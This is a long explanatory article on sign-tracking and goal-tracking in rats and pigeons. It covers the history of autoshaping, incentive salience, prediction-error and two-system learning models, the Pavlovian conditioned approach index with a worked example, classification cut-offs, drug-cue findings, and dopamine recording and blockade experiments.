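# Sign-Tracking and Goal-Tracking: Different Motivations from the Same Training

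## Cues, rewards and the two behaviors

Sign-tracking and goal-tracking are two behaviors that animals develop when a signal regularly comes a few seconds before food. A sign-tracking animal approaches the signal and handles it. A goal-tracking animal goes to the place where the food will arrive. Experimental psychologists have studied the pair since the 1970s, mostly in pigeons and rats. The two behaviors interest them largely because animals with the same training often behave differently.

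The usual experiment puts a rat in a small chamber with a food cup in the middle of one wall and a slot beside it. A metal lever slides out of the slot at unpredictable times, and a light behind it comes on. Eight seconds later the lever withdraws, the light goes off, and a pellet drops into the cup. Nothing the rat does affects this sequence. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, ran it 25 times a day for five days, with gaps of 30 to 150 seconds. They did not keep the rats hungry, and before introducing the lever they gave each rat a day or two to learn that pellets arrive in the cup.

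By the fifth day, some rats run to the lever as soon as it comes out and press, sniff and gnaw it until it withdraws, then go to the cup and eat. Others go straight to the cup and keep pushing their heads into it while the lever is out, although the cup is still empty. The rest do some of both. In a large sample, each group makes up about a third. The lever is the cue, called the "conditioned stimulus" in the research literature, and the pellet is the reward, or "unconditioned stimulus".

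Both behaviors are learned, and Meyer and colleagues found that rats acquire them at a comparable rate. Rats that get the lever and the pellets at unrelated times develop neither. By the end of training, goal-trackers put their heads into the food cup far more often while the lever is out than between trials, so they are not just generally drawn to the cup. They have learned that the lever predicts food as surely as sign-trackers have.

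### From pecking pigeons to two names

Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at signals for food, but he kept them restrained. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) point out in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* that free dogs might have walked up to the bell. In 1937 the psychologist Zener reported that some unrestrained dogs moved slightly toward the bell before backing up to eat, others glanced at it and then stared at the food pan, and a few looked back and forth.

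Little came of this until 1968, when Brown and Jenkins were looking for a way to save labor. Researchers at the time trained pigeons by hand to peck a lit disk, or "key", rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck. Brown and Jenkins instead lit the key and then delivered grain, whatever the bird did. Lewon and Domjan (2026) recount in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. The procedure was named autoshaping because the birds had in effect trained themselves. Peterson and colleagues soon repeated it in rats, with one lever that always preceded food and another that never did. The rats licked and gnawed the food lever. When the reward was electrical stimulation of the brain instead, they mostly sniffed and pawed at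 the lever.

Hearst and Jenkins introduced the term "sign-tracking" in 1974. *Stimulus- and feeder-directed behavior in a long-box* (van Hest, van Haaren and colleagues, 1986) quotes their definition, which was broader than today's usage. It covered movement toward or away from a stimulus because of that stimulus's relation to a reward or to the absence of one. Hearst and Jenkins also built a long box with the key at one end and the feeder at the other. Pigeons walked the length of the box to peck the key, and they kept doing so even when the grain was available so briefly that the walk made them miss it.

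Robert Boakes described the opposite habit, goal-tracking, in 1977. His pigeons, tested in a long box, approached the feeder only after a great deal of training. In the same chapter, *Performance on Learning to Associate a Stimulus with Positive Reinforcement*, Boakes argued that a full theory of conditioning needs one model of how an animal learns an association and another of how the association turns into behavior. For a long time researchers could get by with only the first, but the second is hard to avoid when two rats have learned the same thing and behave differently.

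Training conditions also matter, sometimes more than the individual animal. Van Hest and colleagues put 12 pigeons in a long box with the key and feeder 60 centimeters apart. When food came at irregular intervals and the key lit up only shortly beforehand, five of six birds pecked the key. When food came at fixed intervals, so that the passage of time was as good a signal as the light, none of the other six pecked it, and they tended to wait near the feeder. The kind of cue matters too. Rats will approach a light that precedes food, but they go to the food cup when the cue is a clicker. Changing the procedure can therefore push a whole group toward one behavior. It is more puzzling that animals trained under the same procedure still divide between the two.

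### Why it matters that the food is free

In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event goes with another, such as the lever with the pellet. In instrumental learning (also called operant learning), the reward depends on what the animal does, as when food comes only if it presses a lever. The two procedures are easier to separate than the learning they produce. Lewon and Domjan argue that every instrumental procedure also pairs some surrounding stimulus with the reward, so Pavlovian learning can always occur too. A Pavlovian procedure doesn't have to make the reward depend on behavior, and the lever-and-pellet experiment is designed so that the pellet comes whatever the animal does.

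Pecking a key and pressing a lever were the textbook instrumental acts, so a skeptic could say that the pigeon pecked once by chance, grain happened to follow, and the grain then rewarded the peck. Accidental reward cannot explain the first peck, so Brown and Jenkins concentrated on it. They showed that it came sooner when light preceded grain than when the two were unpaired or in reverse order. Accidental reward might still explain why the pigeon kept pecking after grain had followed its earlier pecks.

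Williams and Williams closed most of that gap in 1969 with an omission procedure. They lit the key for six seconds and then gave grain, unless the bird pecked during that trial. All ten birds that started under this rule still began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Others that moved to the rule later were still pecking after more than 1,000 trials. *Pavlovian conditioning with heat reinforcement produces stimulus-directed pecking in chicks* (1973) reported the same outcome with a different reward. In a cold chamber, chicks pecked a small disk that lit up before a heat lamp came on, even when pecking prevented the heat. Chicks do not peck at warmth, so they cannot simply have been treating the disk as a substitute for the reward.

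Van Hest and colleagues describe a flaw in the omission test. A bird that pecks a lot sees many lights with no food after them, which weakens the pairing between light and food. A fall in pecking could therefore come from the weaker pairing or from the loss of accidental reward, so the test is a poor measure of how much accidental reward contributes. The flaw does not affect the main finding, which is that pecking appears and persists even when its only effect is to prevent food delivery. Accidental reward is harder to rule out for goal-tracking, because a rat whose nose is already in the cup when the pellet lands eats a moment sooner.

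Still, each rat in these experiments gets the same 125 pellets over five days on the same kind of schedule, whether it gnaws the lever or waits. The payoffs the experimenter set therefore can't explain why the rats behave differently. That explanation is harder to rule out for artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning, because engineers make the reward depend on the agent's actions, so its early choices change which rewards it gets later.

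### A cue that predicts and a cue that is wanted

The lever is a good predictor of reward for both kinds of rat. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues draw the distinction that most later work has adopted: the lever evokes a learned response in both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, but for sign-trackers it is also attractive and strongly "wanted". This extra property is called incentive salience, meaning whatever makes a cue attractive and wanted in its own right, beyond what it predicts.

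"Wanted" is in quotation marks because it refers here to incentive salience. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) separates wanting in this sense from liking, the pleasure a reward gives, and learning, the knowledge of what predicts what. Ordinary talk about reward doesn't distinguish the three. Wanting need not be conscious or reasonable. Heck and colleagues give the example of a phone notification, whose sound produces an almost automatic urge to check the device. Someone else might hear the same sound, know equally well that a message has arrived, and feel no urge to check.

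Meyer and colleagues describe three behavioral signs that a cue has incentive salience. Animals approach it, they will work to get it, even learning a new action to do so, and its appearance can prompt them to seek the reward again. Approach is the easiest to measure, but the second sign is more telling. To test it, the experimenters remove the food cup and give the rat two holes to poke its nose into. Poking one makes the lever appear for a few seconds, poking the other does nothing, and no food ever comes. A rat that pokes for the lever is working for the cue alone, which makes the cue a conditioned reinforcer.

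Flagel and colleagues ran this test on rats from two lines, one that reliably sign-tracks and one that reliably goal-tracks. The sign-tracking line worked harder for the lever, but the goal-tracking line still worked for it more than control rats for which lever and food had been unrelated. The difference between the lines therefore seems to be a large one of degree, and "wanted by one kind and merely informative to the other" is a convenient shorthand for it.

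Meyer and colleagues suggest that an animal might want a lever because, outside the laboratory, the sign and the food are usually in the same place. A hungry bird does well to peck at a wormhole before it sees the worm. The habit seems foolish only when an experimenter separates the sign from the reward, as in one experiment where a terrycloth object signaled the arrival of a female quail and some males kept copulating with the object after she arrived.

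### Two ways of learning a value

Most explanations of the split start from prediction error, the difference between the reward that occurs and the reward that was expected. A learner keeps a number for how much reward a cue promises and shifts it by a fraction of the error each time:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

Here $V$ is the current value, $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the lever has a value of 0.5, the pellet is a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is 0.5, a tenth of that is 0.05, and the new value is 0.55. On the next trial the error is 0.45 and the value rises to 0.595. If no pellet came on that trial, the error would be −0.55 and the value would fall to 0.495. As the value nears 1, the error shrinks toward zero and learning stops.

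In classic models of conditioning, a stronger association just means more responding. Iliescu, Dwyer and Honey (2020), in *Individual differences in the nature of conditioned behavior across a conditioned stimulus*, object that these models describe how strongly an animal expects food but not what it does about it. A single measure of associative strength cannot explain why one rat goes to the lever and another to the food cup. They propose a model in which animals differ in how salient they find the cue and the reward. The more salient the cue is relative to the reward it calls up, the more of the rat's responding goes to the lever.

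A more common remedy gives the animal two learning systems. Suppose a woman turns left out of her office every day because a bakery down that street sells good rolls. If her learning is model-free, each good roll has raised a stored value attached to turning left, by the update rule above, and she turns left because that value is high, without needing to know where the turn leads. If her learning is model-based, she knows that the street leads to the bakery and its rolls, and she works out each day whether the trip is worth it. On most days, both kinds of learning produce the same behavior. But if a colleague tells her that the bakery has closed, a model-based learner stops turning left at once, while a model-free learner still feels drawn to the left, and the pull fades only after she has gone to the closed bakery several times.

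On this account, sign-trackers rely mainly on model-free learning and goal-trackers mainly on model-based learning. For a sign-tracker, the lever has gained value through many prediction errors, which dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, may carry. A goal-tracker knows that the lever leads to a pellet in the cup, so it goes to the cup. The account requires model-free value to attach to the lever itself, because value attached to the whole situation of being in the chamber with the lever out would give the rat no reason to prefer the lever to the cup. Heck and colleagues think the evidence converges on the two-system account. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* extends it to the omission experiments and explains conflicting results from two groups of birds by supposing that the two systems controlled behavior to different degrees in each group.

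### The same training and different results

Even if the two-system account is right, it doesn't explain why different rats rely on different systems. Two ideas from machine learning help to state this problem precisely.

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its chance elements, such as the starting weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that training changes), the order of the data, and the actions an agent samples. Two training runs with the same code and the same seed should come out the same. If only the seed changes, the task stays the same but the chance elements differ.

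Learning is path dependent when its final result depends on the order of events or on chance events during training, as well as on the task. The update rule above is not path dependent, because a value that starts at 0 and a value that starts at 0.9 both end up close to 1 if the pellets keep coming. Learning would be path dependent if a rat that happened to sniff the lever on the first morning came to want it permanently, while a rat that happened to be facing the cup never did.

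Rats given the same training may develop different motivations because of what they bring to it, such as their genes or rearing, because of small accidents in the first few trials, or both. Their experiences of the training also differ. Over five days the lever is out for less than 17 minutes in total, and a rat that spends those minutes gnawing it has a different experience from a rat that spends them with its head in the cup. Proponents of shard theory, a proposal about how reinforcement gives rise to values, ask a similar question about what makes the motivations of artificial agents differ. Unlike with rats, an experimenter can train the same artificial learner again from the beginning and change only the random seed.

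## How rats given the same lever and food pairings divide

Much later work on the split builds on an experiment by Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel of the University of Michigan. In *Dissociating the Predictive and Incentive Motivational Properties of Reward-Related Cues* (2009), they compared rats that approached the lever with rats that did not, and asked whether the first group also wanted the lever more. After the usual five days of training, they ranked the rats by how often each had touched the lever and divided them into thirds. The top third were the sign-trackers, the bottom third the goal-trackers, and the middle third the intermediates.

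Meyer and colleagues pooled records from nearly 1,900 rats that the same laboratory trained this way between 2004 and 2010. On the first day, most rats favored the food cup, probably because they had just spent a day or two collecting pellets from it. Rats that visited the cup often while the lever was out also tended to visit it often between trials, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

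By the fifth day, that correlation had fallen to 0.47. Goal-trackers now made fewer visits between trials and many more while the lever was out. Over the same days, sign-trackers reached the lever sooner, touched it on more trials and pressed it more often.

### Working for the lever alone

A rat that gnaws the lever may want it, or it may only have picked up a habit of running to that spot and biting. To separate the two, Robinson and Flagel used a nose-poke test, in which the trained movement was no use. The day after training, they moved the lever to the middle of the wall, where the food cup had been, with a hole on either side. For 40 minutes, each poke into the active hole brought the lever out for two to four seconds. Pokes into the other hole did nothing, and no food came.

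Sign-trackers worked harder for the lever than goal-trackers did, and by 2012 two further studies had found the same. Meyer and colleagues scored each of Robinson and Flagel's rats on how much it had favored the lever over the cup in training. The score correlated at 0.64 with the measure of how hard the rat worked for the lever. In a second set of rats, which Anna Lomanowska and colleagues had tested in Toronto, the correlation was 0.62. Squaring these correlations shows that about two-fifths of the variation in how hard the rats worked went with how much they had favored the lever in training, which is a lot for two quite different tests.

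Movement alone can't easily explain this result. The rat has no lever to run to until it has done something new in a different spot. A merely restless rat would poke both holes about equally, so the experimenters can subtract pokes into the useless hole from pokes into the active one. Pushing the nose into a hole in the wall is also much closer to what goal-trackers do at the food cup than to what sign-trackers do at the lever, so if the rats had carried over only their movements, the goal-trackers should have poked more.

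Goal-trackers had also learned that the lever predicted food, but they poked less, so expecting food doesn't by itself explain why sign-trackers poked more. Meyer and colleagues cite a similar difference in rats that had learned to work for food and then stopped because none came. The return of a food cue revived the work more in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers.

A rat can also want a cue and still wait at the food cup, at least when the cue is a sound with no obvious place to go to. When the cue is a tone, all rats go to the cup. Meyer and colleagues report that the tone is then an equally effective conditioned reinforcer for sign-trackers and goal-trackers, as classified by their behavior toward a lever. When the cue combined a sound with something visible, the sound alone was again equally effective in both groups, but the visible part was much more effective in sign-trackers. Goal-trackers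 can therefore come to want cues, but they differ from sign-trackers in how little they come to want a cue like the lever, which they could walk up to and touch.

A weakness of the nose-poke test is that when a sign-tracker's poke produces the lever, the rat runs over and gnaws on it instead of continuing to poke. *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits*, based on a large and genetically mixed sample of male and female rats, argues that pokes therefore understate how much sign-trackers value the lever. In that sample, approach during training predicted lever presses during the test much better than it predicted pokes for the lever. The researchers proposed an "Incentive Value Index" that combines pokes into both holes with lever presses. Sign-trackers scored higher on it than goal-trackers or intermediates, and females scored higher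 than males.

The drawback of this correction is that pressing the lever is the behavior that defined the groups, so counting it brings back some of the worry about habitual movement that the nose-poke test was meant to remove. Approach in training also accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in the new index, a weaker link than in the earlier studies. The rats and the measure were both different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the larger sample is a reason to suspect that 0.64 is on the high side. The difference in wanting looks real, but a rat's behavior toward the lever in training only moderately predicts how hard it will later work to see the lever.

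### Scoring a single rat

Cutting a ranking into thirds is a crude way to form groups. It guarantees equal numbers of sign-trackers and goal-trackers, however the rats behave. If every rat in a batch preferred the lever, a third would still be labeled goal-trackers. The ranking also ignores entries into the food cup. A rat with 15 lever contacts and 100 cup entries gets the same rank as one with 15 lever contacts and no cup entries, although the first is plainly goal-tracking and the second is doing very little.

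Meyer and colleagues replaced the ranking with a score, the Pavlovian conditioned approach index, which compares what a rat does at the lever with what it does at the cup. It has three parts, all of which use only the seconds when the lever is out:

$$\text{response bias} = \frac{L - C}{L + C}$$

$$\text{probability difference} = p_L - p_C$$

$$\text{latency score} = \frac{t_C - t_L}{8}$$

Here $L$ is the number of lever presses in a session and $C$ the number of cup entries. $p_L$ and $p_C$ are the shares of trials with at least one press and with at least one entry, and $t_L$ and $t_C$ are the average times in seconds before the first press and the first entry. The 8 is the length of the cue in seconds. Each of the three parts runs from −1, for a rat that only visits the cup, to +1, for a rat that only handles the lever. Their average is the day's score, and the index is the average of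 the scores for days 4 and 5.

Take an invented rat with the following record:

| | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lever presses / cup entries | 60 / 20 | 90 / 10 |
| Trials with a press / with an entry (of 25) | 22 / 10 | 24 / 6 |
| Average seconds to lever / to cup | 3.0 / 6.6 | 2.0 / 7.2 |
| Response bias | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability difference | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Latency score | 0.45 | 0.65 |
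| Score for the day | 0.48 | 0.72 |

On day 4 the response bias is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20), or 0.50. The probability difference is 22/25 − 10/25, or 0.48, and the latency score is (6.6 − 3.0) / 8, or 0.45. These three scores average 0.48. The same steps give 0.72 for day 5, so the rat's index, the average of the two days, is 0.60.

Meyer and colleagues call a rat a sign-tracker if it scores +0.5 or above and a goal-tracker if it scores −0.5 or below, so this rat is a sign-tracker. Based on its day 4 score alone, it would have been an intermediate.

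Meyer and colleagues chose 0.5 as the cut-off after examining the behavior of 370 rats trial by trial. Rats scoring above 0.5 or below −0.5 made only one of the two responses on more than half of the trials. Rats scoring in between mostly made both while the lever was out. The groups are more sharply separated than the cut-off might suggest, because the average sign-tracker or goal-tracker stuck to its own response on more than 80 percent of trials. They still describe the cut-off as somewhat arbitrary.

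In the full sample of 1,878 rats, 657 were sign-trackers (35 percent), 571 were goal-trackers (30 percent) and 650 were intermediates (35 percent). The index also predicted results on the nose-poke test slightly better than the old ranking by thirds. In the Toronto rats, the correlation was 0.62 for the index and 0.53 for the ranking.

### Two kinds of rat, or two ends of a scale

Meyer and colleagues interpreted their sample as containing two distinct subpopulations. On the first day, scores clustered toward goal-tracking. By the fourth and fifth days, they had spread out and formed two peaks, one toward each end of the scale. Sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates remained distinct in rats trained for up to 22 days, so it is unlikely that all intermediates are slow learners that would eventually become sign-trackers or goal-trackers. Individual rats can still move along the scale.

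However, part of the two-humped shape comes from how the index works. A rat that touches the lever once on every trial and never visits the cup gets +1 for both response bias and probability difference, and so does a rat that gnaws the lever for all eight seconds. Both measures have a ceiling, and every rat that sticks to one response reaches it. Such rats can still differ in their latency scores, which is partly why Meyer and colleagues kept latency in the index.

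The two responses are also less opposed than they appear on a single scale. By day 5, lever presses and cup entries correlated at −0.58, so rats that pressed the lever more tended to enter the cup less, but there were many exceptions.

Scores in other samples don't always form the two humps. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports on 48 rats trained with a lever, a flashing light and a liquid sucrose reward. Their scores spread broadly and leaned toward goal-tracking. Every rat visited the reward receptacle to some degree, and none came close to tracking the lever exclusively.

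Godin and Huppé-Gourgues (2025), in *Behavior classification*, plotted rats by their separate scores for lever presses, cup entries and latency instead of the combined index, and saw no distinct clusters. They suspect that the underlying tendency follows a bell curve and that days of repetitive training exaggerate it into two humps. They assume the bell curve and do not demonstrate it, but the exaggeration could happen because a rat cannot bite the lever and put its head in the cup at the same time. If a rat usually follows whichever pull is slightly stronger, a small difference in pull becomes a large difference in behavior, and rats that differ only by degree will look like two types.

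Recent reviews lean toward the continuum. Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues (2026), in *When cues take the wheel*, describe the labels as thresholds that researchers impose on graded variation, and Datta, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond dopamine*, place the intermediates on a continuum between the other two groups. This view seems to fit the evidence better. Rats at the two ends behave very differently, and comparing them is a sensible way to study what causes the difference. But the proportion of rats classed as sign-trackers, one third, depends on where Meyer and colleagues put the line, and it would be a mistake to look for a cause that switches a rat into one of exactly two or three states.

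### Where to draw the line

If the groups are slices of a continuum, researchers have to choose where to divide them, and laboratories have chosen differently. Godin and Huppé-Gourgues found cut-offs of 0.3, 0.33, 0.4 and 0.5 in common use, as well as one study that used −0.53 and +0.59. Some researchers average the last two days of training and others use only the last day, and training lasts from four to seven days. Even Robinson's laboratory has varied its rule, and its paper *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* uses a cut-off of 0.4. The invented rat with an index of 0.60 is a sign-tracker under all of these rules, but a rat at 0.45 is a sign-tracker in some laboratories and an intermediate in others.

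A cut-off of 0.5 can also leave few animals in the two extreme groups. *Individual Variation in Intrinsic Neuronal Properties of Nucleus Accumbens Core and Shell* used this cut-off to classify 31 rats and found 10 sign-trackers, 7 goal-trackers and 14 intermediates. An experiment comparing only sign-trackers and goal-trackers would exclude nearly half of those rats.

Godin and Huppé-Gourgues propose letting the scores in each sample determine the cut-offs. They tried two ways of doing this. The first, k-means clustering, is a standard algorithm that sorts the scores into a chosen number of groups, here three, so that each score lies as close as possible to the average of its own group. The second, which they call the derivative method, draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and looks at the inner side of each hump. The goal-tracking cut-off goes where the curve falls most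 steeply toward the middle, and the sign-tracking cut-off where it rises most steeply again. They applied both methods and the fixed cut-off to a pooled sample of 189 rats and to 34 rats from a single colony:

| Method | 189 rats: sign-trackers / goal-trackers / intermediates | 34 rats: sign-trackers / goal-trackers / intermediates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of ±0.5 | 65 / 39 / 85 | 11 / 2 / 21 |
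| k-means | 100 / 50 / 39 | 18 / 8 / 8 |
| Derivative method | 92 / 40 / 57 | 19 / 8 / 7 |

The counts depend heavily on the method. In the small sample, only two rats counted as goal-trackers under the fixed cut-off, compared with eight under the other methods. Godin and Huppé-Gourgues point out that a laboratory using a fixed cut-off may have to train many more animals to get enough goal-trackers to study. They recommend the derivative method, especially for small samples.

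That solves a practical problem, but neither method can show whether natural groups exist. An algorithm set to find three clusters will return three from any set of scores with enough spread. When the cut-offs come from the sample, a rat's label also depends on which other rats were in the study, which was a fault of the old ranking. By the derivative method, a rat with a score of 0.30 is an intermediate in the larger sample, where the sign-tracking cut-off is 0.36, but a sign-tracker in the smaller sample, where the cut-off is 0.25.

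For most purposes, using the score itself is probably better than using the labels, as Meyer and colleagues did when they correlated it with nose pokes. When a study reports groups, a difference between its sign-trackers and goal-trackers is more trustworthy than a claim about how common each group is, because the rats that change label when the method changes are mostly those near the boundaries.

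### Impulsiveness and drug cues

Sign-tracking is related to how a rat behaves even when there is no lever, which suggests that it is more than a habit of handling levers. Meyer and colleagues report that sign-trackers tend to do worse on tests of impulsive action, in which a rat has to hold back a response until the right moment. They do not differ from other rats on tests of impulsive choice, such as whether a rat takes a small reward now over a larger one later. The link to impulsive action is modest. Scores on one such test accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in attraction to a food cue, a correlation of a little under 0.4, so many sign-trackers are not especially impulsive.

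Goal-trackers do better than sign-trackers on a task that requires sustained attention, but the two groups don't differ systematically in how well they learn other tasks for food.

Evidence linking sign-tracking to novelty-seeking is less consistent. Meyer and colleagues cite one study that found sign-trackers more novelty-seeking, but in the large sample of males and females that produced the Incentive Value Index, attraction to the cue and novelty-seeking were independent traits.

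The evidence on drugs bears more directly on motivation. How a rat behaves toward a food lever before it has had any drug predicts how it will later respond to cocaine cues. According to Meyer and colleagues, sign-trackers are more likely to approach a cocaine cue, work harder for the drug, and are more likely to start seeking it again when given a cue or a small dose after they have stopped. In one experiment without a lever, only sign-trackers came to prefer a tactile cue that had accompanied cocaine. Datta and colleagues cite work by Tunstall and Kearns in which sign-trackers chose cocaine over food more often than goal-trackers did. Dopamine differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

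Researchers have also used alcohol as the reward. Villaruel and Chaudhri (2016), in *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, pooled five experiments in which a lever came out for ten seconds before rats received 0.2 milliliters of 15 percent alcohol. They sorted the rats into the same three groups and then gave them the nose-poke test. Bode and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that an alcohol cue is a stronger conditioned reinforcer for sign-trackers, and that sign-trackers drink more alcohol when they are free to, though the results vary with the training procedure and how experimenters give the alcohol.

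Some drug cues affect goal-trackers more than sign-trackers. Datta and colleagues describe an experiment by Pitchers and colleagues in which a cue that signaled when cocaine was available renewed drug-seeking more in goal-trackers than in sign-trackers. Such a cue is useful mainly as information about the rat's chances of getting the drug, and goal-trackers may be more inclined to act on that information. Disrupting the brain's acetylcholine system, which supports attention, reduced cue-driven cocaine-seeking in goal-trackers but did not change it in sign-trackers.

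## Dopamine recorded and blocked during learning

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in several other areas, including the nucleus accumbens, which is closely involved in motivated behavior. An unexpected reward makes these neurons fire in a brief burst. Once an animal has learned that a cue comes before the reward, they fire at the cue instead and respond much less to the reward. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that a prediction error would also shift from the reward to the cue during learning.

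To see why, the update rule needs a small extension, so that an error can occur when the lever appears as well as when the pellet drops:

$$\delta = R + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $R$ is any reward at that moment, $V_{\text{now}}$ is the value the animal expected a moment earlier, and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the value of what comes next. The rat can't tell when the lever will come out, so $V_{\text{now}}$ is close to zero beforehand, and the lever's appearance produces an error equal to the lever's value. When the pellet drops, the error is the reward minus the lever's value. Suppose the pellet is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.02 and the rat gets 25 trials a day. The lever's value, and so the error when it appears, rises from 0 to about 0.40 after one day and 0.95 after six, by which time the error at the pellet has fallen from 1 to 0.05.

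On one view, this burst is a teaching signal that the brain uses to learn how well each cue predicts reward; on the other, dopamine gives the cue incentive salience. The two are hard to separate because most cues become predictive and attractive together. Flagel and colleagues saw that they could separate them by comparing sign-trackers with goal-trackers. The dopamine response to the lever should grow equally in both kinds of rat if it reflects how well the lever predicts food, but more in sign-trackers if it reflects incentive salience.

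### Six sessions of recording

The researchers placed a carbon-fiber electrode in the core of each rat's nucleus accumbens. Ten times a second, a sweep of voltage oxidized any dopamine at the electrode's surface, and the resulting current showed how much was there. For each trial, they took two peak readings, one in the three seconds after the lever appeared and one in the three seconds after the pellet arrived.

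Ten of the rats came from the two lines bred for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. The five from the more active line became sign-trackers, and the five from the less active line became goal-trackers. Over six sessions, both groups got faster at reaching their respective targets, and at a similar rate, so slower learning in one line could not explain a difference in dopamine.

In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew with training and the response to the pellet shrank, much as in the worked example. In goal-trackers, the lever and the pellet both triggered dopamine release, but neither response changed reliably with training. Trial number accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the lever response among sign-trackers and 0.3 percent among goal-trackers. By the sixth session, sign-trackers had a larger response to the lever and a smaller response to the pellet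 than goal-trackers did.

Eight more bred rats, four from each line, got the lever and the pellets at unrelated times. In both lines, the dopamine response to the pellet stayed high throughout. The drop in the sign-trackers therefore depended on the pairing of lever and pellet, and did not come only from the rats getting used to the pellets or the electrode losing sensitivity.

The bred lines also differ in ways unrelated to the lever. The sign-tracking line is more sensitive to drugs that mimic dopamine, and even before training it released more dopamine in response to food. Flagel and colleagues therefore repeated the recordings in ordinary rats, six of which became sign-trackers and five goal-trackers. These two groups started with similar dopamine responses to food but developed the same patterns as the bred lines. Four rats from each group had four more sessions, and the difference between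 the groups remained.

With groups this small, the lack of a clear change in goal-trackers does not prove that nothing changed. The direct comparison between the groups is more persuasive. In the bred rats, the dopamine response to the lever rose significantly more steeply across trials in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers.

### Seven sessions on a drug and one without it

A recording can show that dopamine changes as a rat learns, but not that the rat needs dopamine to learn. To test whether it does, Flagel and colleagues gave flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors throughout the brain, to rats from the two lines an hour before each of the first seven training sessions. Other rats got saline.

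On the drug, rats from the sign-tracking line largely failed to approach the lever, and rats from the goal-tracking line used the cup much less. This result is ambiguous because dopamine also affects movement. A drugged rat that ignores the cup may not have learned that the lever predicts a pellet, or it may have learned this but been unable to act on it. In an earlier test in already trained rats, moderate and high doses of flupenthixol reduced both behaviors, but also pokes into an unrelated hole. Flagel and colleagues chose a lower dose for the learning experiment, but this cannot remove the ambiguity.

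The researchers gave every rat saline before session 8, so that none was tested under the drug. Rats that had learned during the drugged sessions could now show it, while any that had learned nothing would behave like untreated rats in their first session.

| Line | Treatment in sessions 1–7 | Rats in session 8 | Behavior in session 8, without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-tracking | Saline | 10 | Full sign-tracking |
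| Sign-tracking | Flupenthixol | 22 | About the same as untreated rats in session 1 |
| Goal-tracking | Saline | 10 | Full goal-tracking |
| Goal-tracking | Flupenthixol | 16 | Full goal-tracking |

The goal-trackers had learned in spite of the drug. They could have learned a little during session 8 itself, but untreated rats of the same line responded far less in their first session. Lack of practice can't explain the sign-trackers' failure, since the drug had also kept the goal-trackers from practicing much, and they performed well once it was gone.

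The sign-tracking rats that had trained on the drug did not go to the cup instead. This does not fit easily with the idea that these rats first learn what the lever predicts and dopamine then makes it attractive. If the drug had blocked only the attraction, one might expect the rats to wait at the cup. Perhaps they had learned what the lever predicts but this knowledge had little effect on their behavior, or perhaps they had never learned it. Session 8 measured only lever and cup approach, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

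### A teaching signal for some kinds of learning

Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is not a universal teaching signal. Goal-trackers learned what the lever predicts, yet their dopamine response to food did not shrink as a prediction error should when a reward becomes expected. The recordings came from one part of the brain, so an error signal might have existed elsewhere, but goal-trackers still learned on flupenthixol, which acts on the whole brain. On their interpretation, dopamine takes part selectively in learning that gives a cue incentive salience.

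The negative half of this conclusion has stronger support than the positive half. Flagel and colleagues acknowledge that dopamine in the sign-trackers behaved like a prediction error. On a rival interpretation, dopamine therefore does carry prediction errors, but only for the model-free half of the two-system account, and model-based learning doesn't need it. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* builds this interpretation into a working model. To explain why dopamine in goal-trackers keeps responding to food they expect, the paper proposes that their visits to the empty cup between trials keep undoing what they learn from the pellets.

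The two readings agree more than the original argument suggests. In both, sign-tracking depends on dopamine in a way that goal-tracking does not, and a model-free value attached to a lever would have much of the same effect as incentive salience. A 2026 review by Datta and colleagues describes the 2011 recordings in the rival reading's terms, as a sign that learning to sign-track relies on prediction errors that dopamine encodes. The readings still differ on what dopamine does when a trained rat sees the lever. If dopamine only drives learning, blocking it in a trained rat should not change the rat's behavior at first, but should weaken it over many trials.

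### Blocking dopamine after training

Saunders and Robinson (2012), in *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core*, tested this on trained rats. They injected flupenthixol straight into the accumbens core, to avoid the general slowing that a dose to the whole body can cause. After eight days of ordinary training, 42 rats had sessions with three different doses and with a drug-free injection. The highest dose changed their behavior as follows:

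| Group | Injection | Trials with lever first or only | Trials with cup first or only | Trials with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-trackers (16) | No drug | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| | Flupenthixol | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Intermediates (13) | No drug | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| | Flupenthixol | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| Goal-trackers (13) | No drug | 16% | 78% | 6% |
| | Flupenthixol | 8% | 70% | 22% |

The drug cut the number of trials with a lever visit by about half in every group, but hardly changed the number with a cup visit. The intermediates are the most informative because each of them used both responses. The drug reduced their lever visits and had little effect on their cup visits, so the difference can't come only from comparing two kinds of animal. On trials when an intermediate visited both, it usually went to the lever first without the drug and to the cup first with it. At the highest dose,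 goal-trackers were slightly less likely to approach the cup. No dose changed how often rats visited the cup between trials, which suggests that the drug had not made them sluggish.

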